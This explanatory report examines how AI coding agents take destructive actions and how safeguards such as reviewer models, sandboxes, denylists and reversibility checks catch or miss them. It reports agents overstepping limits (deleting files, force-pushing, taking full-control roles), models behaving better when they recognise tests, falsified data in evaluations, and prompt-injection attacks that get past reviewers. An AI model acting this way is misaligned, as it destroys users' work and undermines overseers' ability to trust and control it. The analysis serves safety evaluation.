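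The trend between generations differed by company. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by stopping more often when they should, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at stopping. The most likely explanation is that restraint depends on whether developers train for it. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra ranged from the data to how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. That fits this explanation, but so many things changed at once that it is impossible to tell which of them helped.

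A lower rate per task doesn't guarantee less harm overall. Astra had a little under half as many level-3 flags as Sol. If people trusted Astra with three times as many tasks as Sol, it would take about 40% more level-3 actions.

### Do the tests predict real use?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In OpenAI's simulation of internal tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol, so awareness expressed in the models' reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

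Agents may be aware that they are being tested without writing it down. A Hacker News thread on the *System Card* includes a passage in which Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 doesn't always verbalize this awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found explicit awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo considers Astra's low rates weak evidence about its alignment because of this awareness and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

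Awareness that an environment is simulated can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI notes that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and an agent that correctly concludes its target is fake may attack it more readily. That would make the 60 attacks less alarming. But AISI adds that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going outside their permitted bounds.

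OpenAI's simulations have some support from real use. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The simulation for GPT-5.6 also predicted the increase OpenAI then saw internally. Within days of the release, users reported deletions of the general kind OpenAI had warned about. But the simulation was based on OpenAI's own staff, and the company cautions that it doesn't directly measure safety for outside customers, who have different projects and habits.

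An agent's behavior also depends on its harness. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3% of runs in the Claude Code harness and 43.1% in OpenCode. Even with the same harness, results vary from run to run. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on their tasks three times, and on 16.2% of the tasks where it should have stopped, it stopped in some runs but not in others.

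## How well does a second model judge a proposed action?

An agent that proposes a destructive step has usually already judged it acceptable, so asking the same agent to check itself may not help much. Trębacz and colleagues argue that OpenAI optimizes the main agent to finish the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval as another obstacle. A separate reviewer model only has to decide whether one action should run.

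Anthropic's auto mode in Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex both use a second model to judge proposed actions, and both companies have published test results.

### Auto mode, step by step

Auto mode began as an option in March 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The user's rules still come first, and read-only actions and most edits in the project folder skip review. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and the launch of subagents. The company's March article describes two checks:

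1. The reviewer first makes a fast check, answering only "block" or "allow", with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it answers "allow", the action runs.
2. If it answers "block", the reviewer considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. The second answer is final.

Most actions pass the fast check, so Claude Code rarely has to pay for the slower one.

The reviewer works from more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and instructions for interpreting what the user wants. Anthropic instructs it to judge an action's real effect, not just the wording of the command. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer should evaluate the script. It should also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorize a repair.

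Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which makes the reviewer more important. An agent told to "clean up old branches" is less likely to ask which ones, so the reviewer may be the only check that can stop it from deleting the wrong ones.

#### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It removes the outputs because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate scanner checks the outputs before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

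This has a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the reviewer can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a list of the user's jobs from one it made up.

When Anthropic added the explanations and outputs, the reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, the reviewer had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since added selected facts, such as whether there is uncommitted work and whether an upload's destination is public.

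#### After a refusal

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. In an unattended run, where nobody can answer a prompt, the action stays blocked and the agent continues.

The user can also overrule many blocks by telling the agent that the action is allowed, but the wording matters. For example, a force-push overwrites the shared copy of a branch, which can discard colleagues' work. Anthropic explains that "you can force-push" isn't enough because the user has to name the branch. The approval then covers one force-push, unless the user says it is a standing permission.

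### How Codex's Auto-review differs

Codex's reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. According to OpenAI, these include running a command outside the sandbox, editing a file outside the permitted folders and making a blocked network connection.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands inside the project | Usually reviewed | Not reviewed if the sandbox allows them |
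| Agent's visible messages | Withheld from the reviewer | Included |
| Output of tools | Withheld, apart from selected facts | Included where relevant |
| Refusals before the agent is interrupted | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Suppose Ana has an uncommitted file in `shop`, and the agent tries to delete it with `rm`. In Codex, the command runs without review because the sandbox lets the agent change that folder. In auto mode, the command normally goes to the reviewer, which by default should block commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. If the agent tries to delete Ana's photos instead, Codex's sandbox stops the deletion without a review, while auto mode without a sandbox relies on a rule or a model to catch the mistake.

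OpenAI's reviewer also has more information. It can look up missing facts with read-only commands, though it rarely does. In the job example, it could see where the number came from. But it also reads text that an attacker might have written.

After a refusal, the Codex agent has to find a substantially safer method or stop and ask. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

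### What the second check gains and loses

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Error | Test set | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

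The second check reviews only the actions that the fast check flagged for blocking, so it can reduce false positives but can't catch dangerous actions that the fast check allowed. Every dangerous action it releases by mistake is an additional miss.

Anthropic accepted this because the fast check alone would make auto mode tedious. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, the permission prompts would return after about 235 harmless actions, when the agent reached its twentieth refusal. At 0.4%, they would return after about 5,000.

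The 17% figure is much less certain than the 0.4%. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about 9 misses, and a 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 52 runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The reviewer might therefore miss one overeager action in eleven, or nearly one in three. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

The interval doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from how the cases were chosen. An Anthropic employee had refused each of the 52 actions, or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to notice.

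#### Why most misses concern consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a force-push or deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to force-push, although the user hadn't mentioned that. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the new action.

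Danger is easier to judge than consent because much of it is visible in the command. A force-push can overwrite work no matter who asked for it. Consent depends on what the user meant, and people rarely spell out how far a request extends. Consent may be even harder to judge without the agent's explanations. If the agent asks a question in an ordinary message and the user replies "yes, go ahead", the reviewer sees the reply but presumably not the question.

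Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix the problem, but the drawbacks of every new version outweighed the benefits. The current requirement that users name the branch before a force-push directly addresses this kind of error and probably helps, but Anthropic's August article on auto mode doesn't give a new miss rate for real overeager actions. The best published figure is still 17%, which was measured on an older reviewer that most users no longer have because the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

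### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

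Those figures show that Auto-review rarely interrupts people. They don't measure its safety, because nobody reports how many of the 713 approved actions should have been refused. OpenAI also calls the snapshot illustrative, since the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox settings.

OpenAI measured safety mostly on synthetic cases, because dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the overeager actions, which include irreversible operations, unintended data transfers and weakened security. It missed 9.7%, while Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%. These rates don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI wrote or adapted its cases for the test, while Anthropic's came from real sessions, where the user's wishes are often ambiguous.

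OpenAI's main figure for prompt injection is 99.3%, which covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. According to a footnote, it falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If those judgments were right, 90.2% understates the reviewer's performance, but it is still the more relevant figure for someone worried about lost files.

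The evidence on false positives also has a weakness. OpenAI tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. But people approve almost everything, so some of those requests may have been dangerous, and refusing them would have counted as false positives.

Consent also matters in Codex, where the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorized it clearly enough, according to OpenAI's *running codex safely*. The published scores don't separate mistakes about authorization from mistakes about danger, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's reviewer has the same weakness as Anthropic's.

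Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. In its own testing, OpenAI found cases where someone could mislead its reviewer, Auto-review, and it doesn't expect such systems ever to provide certainty. It also says Auto-review isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Some users already act on such warnings. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production systems.

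### What Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic published more evidence in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on several plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the reviewer caught far more planted commands than people did, which shows how well it recognizes obvious danger. The other evidence comes from real sessions and deliberate attacks.

#### The flagged sessions

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested. It drew the sessions only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data.

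This isn't a randomized comparison, because users chose their own mode and may have approved by hand when the work was riskier.

Comparing only flagged sessions could also distort the results. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and ten in each contained serious unrequested harm. The two modes would be equally dangerous. But if the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share would be 10/159, or 6.3%, in manual mode and 10/417, or 2.4%, in auto mode. Auto mode might have more false alarms just because its sessions run longer. The bias could also go the other way, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged or unflagged sessions needed to check.

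Anthropic could have avoided both problems by turning on auto mode for a random half of its users first and counting the harm in all their sessions. The existing comparison is still mildly encouraging, since the gap is large and is in the same direction as in the experiment with testers.

#### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

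The held-back attacks make this test more convincing than one on the shared set alone, because Anthropic couldn't tune the reviewer to them. But Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode misses a dangerous action in ordinary work.

#### The prompt-injection comparison

Anthropic also paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code and Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each while the agents used a browser. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or data theft.

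| Agent | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% of attacks succeeded (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The left-hand column explains most of the difference, although Anthropic emphasizes the right-hand one. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without any reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The result is good evidence of the models' own resistance but very weak evidence about auto mode. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate fell by about 70% when the tester switched from full-access mode to Auto-review. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, which full-access mode also turns off.

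The comparison used the versions available on 17 July. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, without the safeguards that each company builds into its browser extension.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were repeats of only 72 scenarios, so an attempt in a new scenario could still succeed. Willison (2026) called for more independent confirmation when the results appeared. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher reported successful attacks on auto mode on 26 August. The samples were small, and the attacks were outside the set that Trajectory Labs had used.

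#### Actions blocked at Anthropic and Gusto

Anthropic uses auto mode for its own work, and its August article describes three actions that the reviewer blocked. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent in a long session tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a cluster). It had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs using hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, but the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

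These are realistic mistakes, and the second could have been very expensive. The examples show that the reviewer sometimes prevents serious harm, but Anthropic chose them as successes, so they don't show how often it fails.

Gusto's experience is harder to interpret because the refusals it reports could all be mistakes. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of one team's session transcripts included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken refusal (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10). Someone would have to read the refused actions to find out whether any were dangerous.

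### Independent tests with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests where an agent could easily act on the wrong thing. They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files in a simulated company. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for a particular ticket, and the list of jobs includes others with similar names that the agent must leave alone.

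The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something the user hadn't authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a false-negative rate of 81.0%. In 51 of these cases, the agent had edited a file in the project folder, so the action never reached the reviewer.

Those edits probably make auto mode look worse than it would in practice. The simulation kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder, so an agent could "delete" a job or file by editing a list. A real cluster usually keeps such records elsewhere. But some projects keep live settings in their own files, where a gap in review could matter.

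Among the actions that did reach the reviewer, it allowed 64 of 91 unauthorized changes (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones (31.9%). It allowed 17 of 22 unauthorized changes to branches, even though Anthropic gives "clean up old branches" as an example of a request where auto mode would block the deletion. Ji and colleagues suspect that the reviewer responds to how many things a command affects and doesn't verify that each one belongs to the user. The reviewer can't easily verify this because it doesn't receive the output that would show who owns them.

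With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when it ran without any approval. That is about four more tasks out of 128, with one attempt at each, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% rate, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other. They warn against comparing the two rates. Their results fit Anthropic's finding that the reviewer is worse at judging consent than danger. But they tested only one agent model on the April version, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer.

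### When the command doesn't show the effect

Even a reviewer that understood consent perfectly could approve a destructive command if it didn't know what the command would do. For example, `make clean` is commonly used to delete temporary build files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the command removes only a build folder in one project but all the source code and Git history in another.

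One benchmark has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, and only the code inside the tool differs. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% on SABER, a broader set of 682 coding tasks by another team.

Wu and colleagues used auto mode's rules and procedure but replaced the models, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. These therefore aren't error rates for Anthropic's product. The results are better evidence about what a reviewer can learn from a command's text than about how good Anthropic's model is.

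#### Running the command before judging it

Wu and colleagues propose Caper, a system that combines a reviewer with a snapshot so that mistakes can be reversed. Before running a command, Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated environment. It then runs the command with the network off and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the copy and tells the agent why.

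In one task, the user asked for a database migration, which changes how a database organizes its data. The agent's command also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer rejected the command. The agent then made a backup, ran only the migration script and finished the job with the tables intact.

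When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on their own tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. The smaller drop on SABER suggests that hidden effects cause only part of the harm there.

They also varied what the reviewer received in a separate test outside Claude Code:

| Information given to the reviewer | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
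|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A suspicious reviewer model can prevent most of the harm without running anything, but it also blocks most of the harmless commands that resemble harmful ones. Predicting a command's effects doesn't fix this, because the reviewer's judgment remains uncertain and it still blocks the command. The reviewer can distinguish harmful commands from similar harmless ones when it is given their actual effects.

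The timing and independence of the review also seem to matter. Wu and colleagues tried an alternative that let each command run, showed the agent a summary of the changed files, and left it to undo any damage. With this approach, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the tests on which it did best, so an outside evaluation would be useful. They didn't test Auto-review, because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside the project folder, where Codex's default settings don't call the reviewer.

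Caper adds little delay. The reviewer took about three seconds to decide with or without the report, and the trial run added about half a second to each approved command. But a snapshot can restore only the agent's own environment. If a command would delete a database on another server, a trial run with network access would actually delete it, and a trial run without network access would show only that the command had tried to connect.

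## When should a fixed rule decide, and when should a model?

Fixed rules suit actions that almost nobody would ever want, such as deleting a home directory, and limits that ordinary software can check, such as which folders a command may change. A model is more useful when the same command can be right or disastrous depending on what the user has asked for. Deciding how to divide the cases in between is harder.

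### The case for fixed rules

A rule gives the same verdict on the same command every time, but a model might not. If Ana forbids `git push` and confirms on Monday that the harness blocks it, the harness should still block it on Friday. Suppose instead that a model reviewer lets a particular dangerous command through one time in ten. If the agent proposes that command three times and the verdicts are independent, the chance that it runs at least once is about 27% (1 − 0.9³).

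But a rule also repeats its mistakes. If Ana's denylist omits a command, the harness will miss it every time, whereas a reviewer that misses it once may catch it later. Catching it later doesn't help if the first attempt deleted a database.

An agent can't get around a fixed rule by arguing for an exception. A model that reviews commands is also harder for the agent to persuade if it never receives the agent's explanations, as in Anthropic's auto mode. But the model still relies on the user's messages, so someone who tricks the user can get a harmful action authorized. Users who are tired of prompts can also loosen fixed rules, as many have done by allowing every Python command.

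Rules also stay in force throughout a long conversation. In auto mode, a user can write "don't push", and the reviewer will treat this as a reason to block uploads. But Claude Code condenses long conversations, and Anthropic warns that this can remove the instruction. The company recommends a deny rule when a user needs a guarantee.

The last argument for fixed rules is that they are easy to audit. Anyone can read a list of eight rules in a minute, a team can store it with its code, and OpenAI lets authors attach a reason to each rule. But reading the list shows only what it blocks. Chen and Lin had to run thousands of generated commands to find what such lists leave out. An auditor can also read a model reviewer's instructions, which Claude Code prints on request, but can't tell from them what the model will decide in a particular case.

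### The case for judgment

Running `git reset --hard` in Ana's `shop` folder does harm if she has pending edits that she wants to keep. If she has just written "throw away everything I did today", she has asked to lose the morning's edits. A rule that matches only the command's text gives the same result in all of these situations.

A fixed rule can use more than a command's text. For example, ordinary software can run `git status` and refuse a `git reset --hard` if it finds uncommitted changes. A sandbox also relies on more than the text. This is the best reply to the argument for a model's judgment, and it weakens that argument considerably, because software can often look up a command's target.

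Software can't look up consent. `git status` shows whether Ana has pending edits, but nothing on the disk records whether she wants to keep them. Consent is therefore the strongest reason to use a model, but it is also what reviewers judge worst. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misreading consent.

One remedy is to have the reviewer check whether the user named the action, which is easier than working out what a vague request covers. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to accept only a direct and specific request for the exact action.

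Chen and Lin also point out that model judges reason about the same command text that denylists match against, and that they can hallucinate. Caper addresses the first problem with trial runs that show the reviewer what a command changes.

### What each side proposes

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. Its verdicts can vary, but its policy can include conditions that no command pattern could capture, such as whether the user asked for the action. In their tests, more powerful models were better at recognizing both danger and the user's intentions, so OpenAI may have to sacrifice less as models improve.

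Chen and Lin conclude that a denylist of fixed command patterns is inadequate as the main protection. They would keep the denylist but combine it with other techniques, such as a sandbox or a model that reviews commands. They say the denylist provides most of the protection because users approve nearly every command they are asked about. That reasoning is weaker for Claude Code now that it sends unlisted commands to a reviewer by default.

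The case for fixed controls doesn't depend on denylists, which are the easiest kind to criticize. The one that Willison prefers is a sandbox.

### POLAR: a fixed check on reversibility

POLAR (Kang et al., October 2026) is a fixed check based on both the current state and the proposed action. It runs outside the agent's model and uses no other model to decide.

The person who rates how well each tool's effects can be reversed chooses from five descriptions:

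- Another tool reverses the effect exactly.
- Another tool reverses it while some condition holds.
- Another tool partly makes up for it.
- The action uses something up for good.
- The action affects the outside world.

When the agent proposes a change, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the record of earlier actions, then looks for steps that would undo the change. It refuses the change if it finds none or if they score below 0.80. It can also report which step caused the refusal, so a person can find and correct the description behind the decision.

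Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with a critic that used GPT-4o mini to check each proposed change. On simulated airline tasks, all six agent models scored higher with POLAR than with the critic. Five of the six scored higher with the critic on the shop tasks, and five did on the telephone-company tasks. Compared with having no check, the critic raised scores in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and business, and POLAR raised them in 8. Many of the differences are small, and GPT-4o mini is far behind current models, so a newer critic would probably do better.

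In the shop tests, POLAR blocked actions without considering consent. With gpt-oss-120B as the agent, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods and 103 attempts to exchange them, because these actions were described as affecting the outside world. POLAR blocked 1,745 actions across all the models, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with the small model Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues kept only the descriptions of exact reversals. The airline had none, so POLAR refused almost every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Perhaps a weak agent makes so many bad changes that blocking nearly every change helps. The two strongest agents on the airline tasks, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, did worse with POLAR.

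POLAR also relies on human judgment, because a person chooses the scores and the cutoff in advance. In one logged run, 36.6% of airline decisions included an option that met the 0.80 cutoff, but only 17.6% would have with a cutoff of 0.85. Anyone can inspect and dispute the scores and cutoff, which is an advantage over a model's verdict, but choosing them well is difficult.

### How deployed tools combine rules and models

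Claude Code applies the user's rules before the reviewer, except for broad allow rules, which Anthropic suspends in auto mode. Narrow allow rules stay in force and can still let a destructive option through. Users can close this gap with a setting that suspends all their allow rules for shell commands in auto mode, but then they must wait for the reviewer's verdict on each command.

When Claude Code recognizes an `rm` command aimed at a critical path, such as the home directory, auto mode shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and refuses the deletion if nobody responds. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further such deletions immediately. Refusing by default is sensible for irreversible actions because a mistaken refusal usually only delays the work. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss some commands and says it doesn't replace a sandbox.

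If an action reaches the reviewer, the model applies its instructions in this order:

1. Hard-deny rules block an action even if the user asks for it. The built-in rule covers sending data to untrusted outsiders.
2. Soft-deny rules block destructive actions, such as force-pushes, unless an exception applies.
3. Allow rules make exceptions to the soft-deny rules.
4. An explicit request from the user for that exact action overrides any remaining soft-deny rule.

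The user can carry out an action in the hard-deny category only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. But hard-deny rules are sentences that the reviewer model interprets, so it could still fail to recognize a data leak. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the permission settings for actions that must never run. The harness enforces that rule before the reviewer is involved. A developer's own exception can override a company's soft-deny rule, but not a deny rule in company-managed settings.

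Claude Code refuses an action if the reviewer fails to return a usable verdict. After repeated refusals, Claude Code returns control to the user, and Codex ends the agent's turn. These limits reduce the chance that an agent will keep trying until the reviewer makes a mistake.

Codex first relied on a sandbox and the model's own judgment, and added command rules later. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) describes a November 2025 model update as making "fewer destructive actions such as git reset". In December, Codex began letting users who approved a command save a rule for similar ones, and began suggesting rules when the sandbox blocked something. These rules mainly made exceptions to the sandbox, whereas a denylist adds restrictions. Later that month, OpenAI removed an experimental feature called "command risk assessment", and the release notes give no reason. OpenAI added Auto-review in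 April 2026 and now warns that broad rules often remove the boundary Auto-review is supposed to guard.

### Three mistakes and six safeguards

The table compares how six safeguards would handle three mistakes. "E" marks an entry based on a test or a reported incident involving that kind of mistake. "I" marks an entry inferred from how the safeguard works or from tests of other mistakes.

| Safeguard | Home directory deleted | Production database deleted with a valid credential | User's uncommitted edits reverted |
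|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | Can block the usual command but miss others (E) | Likely to miss a deletion inside a script (I) | Can block a Git reset, even a wanted one, but not an ordinary file edit (I) |
| Permission prompt | User probably approves (I) | Command may not show that the database is live (I) | Command may look routine (I) |
| Sandbox | Protects files outside the project (I) | Helps only if it blocks the connection (I) | Usually allows edits in the project (I) |
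| Trained agent | Has made this mistake (E) | Has made this mistake (E) | Often fails in hard tests (E) |
| Reviewer model | Should block it if asked to review it (I) | May block it or misread consent (I) | Auto mode reviews Git resets; Codex skips edits its sandbox allows (I) |
| Backup | Has restored the files (E) | Has restored the data (E) | Can restore only edits it has already copied (I) |

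Only 6 of the 18 entries rest on direct evidence, and 5 of those concern trained agents or backups. The rest are inferences, which vary in strength. The sandbox entries follow from how operating systems control access to files and networks, so they are fairly reliable. The reviewer entries depend mostly on what Anthropic and OpenAI say their reviewers check. The prompt entries are inferences because Anthropic didn't report separate results for these mistakes in its experiment with planted commands.

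None of the safeguards that act before the damage reliably protects the production database. A read-only credential would, but only for tasks that don't require changing the database.

### Why several checks can miss the same action

It is tempting to estimate the combined protection of two checks by multiplying their miss rates. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions, the pair would miss only 1%. This is correct only if their mistakes are unrelated. In general:

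P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose 8% of dangerous actions are so hard to recognize that both checks always miss them, and each check also misses about 2% of the rest. Each check alone then misses about 10% of dangerous actions, and the two together miss about 8%. Multiplying the individual miss rates would give an estimate of 1%, which is far too low.

The overlap was small in Anthropic's experiment. There were 110 planted commands that both the person and the reviewer missed, about 10 more than expected if their mistakes had been unrelated.

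An agent and its reviewer probably have more failures in common. GPT-5.5 failed about 12% of OpenAI's tests of destructive-action avoidance, and Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions in a separate test. Multiplying the rates gives a combined failure rate of about 1.2%, but that is probably far too low. Auto-review was tested on synthetic cases, while in practice it reviews actions that a trained agent has already chosen, which are likely to be harder to judge. And Codex doesn't call Auto-review when the agent overwrites Ana's edits inside the project folder, so the reviewer doesn't reduce the failure rate in that case.

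Anthropic's 17% miss rate is more useful here because it comes from overeager actions that agents actually proposed, so it already includes cases where the agent and the reviewer made the same mistake.

Shared information makes such mistakes more likely. Claude Code's agent and reviewer both read the project's `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions for the agent. This is useful when the file contains a rule such as "never force-push". But if it wrongly describes a production database as a test copy, both models may accept its deletion. A vague request from the user can mislead both in the same way.

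Several safeguards can also fail together when one setting turns them all off. Full-access mode in Codex removes the sandbox, the permission prompts and Auto-review, so their combined miss rate is irrelevant to someone who uses that mode. A backup still works in full-access mode, provided that the agent can't delete it.
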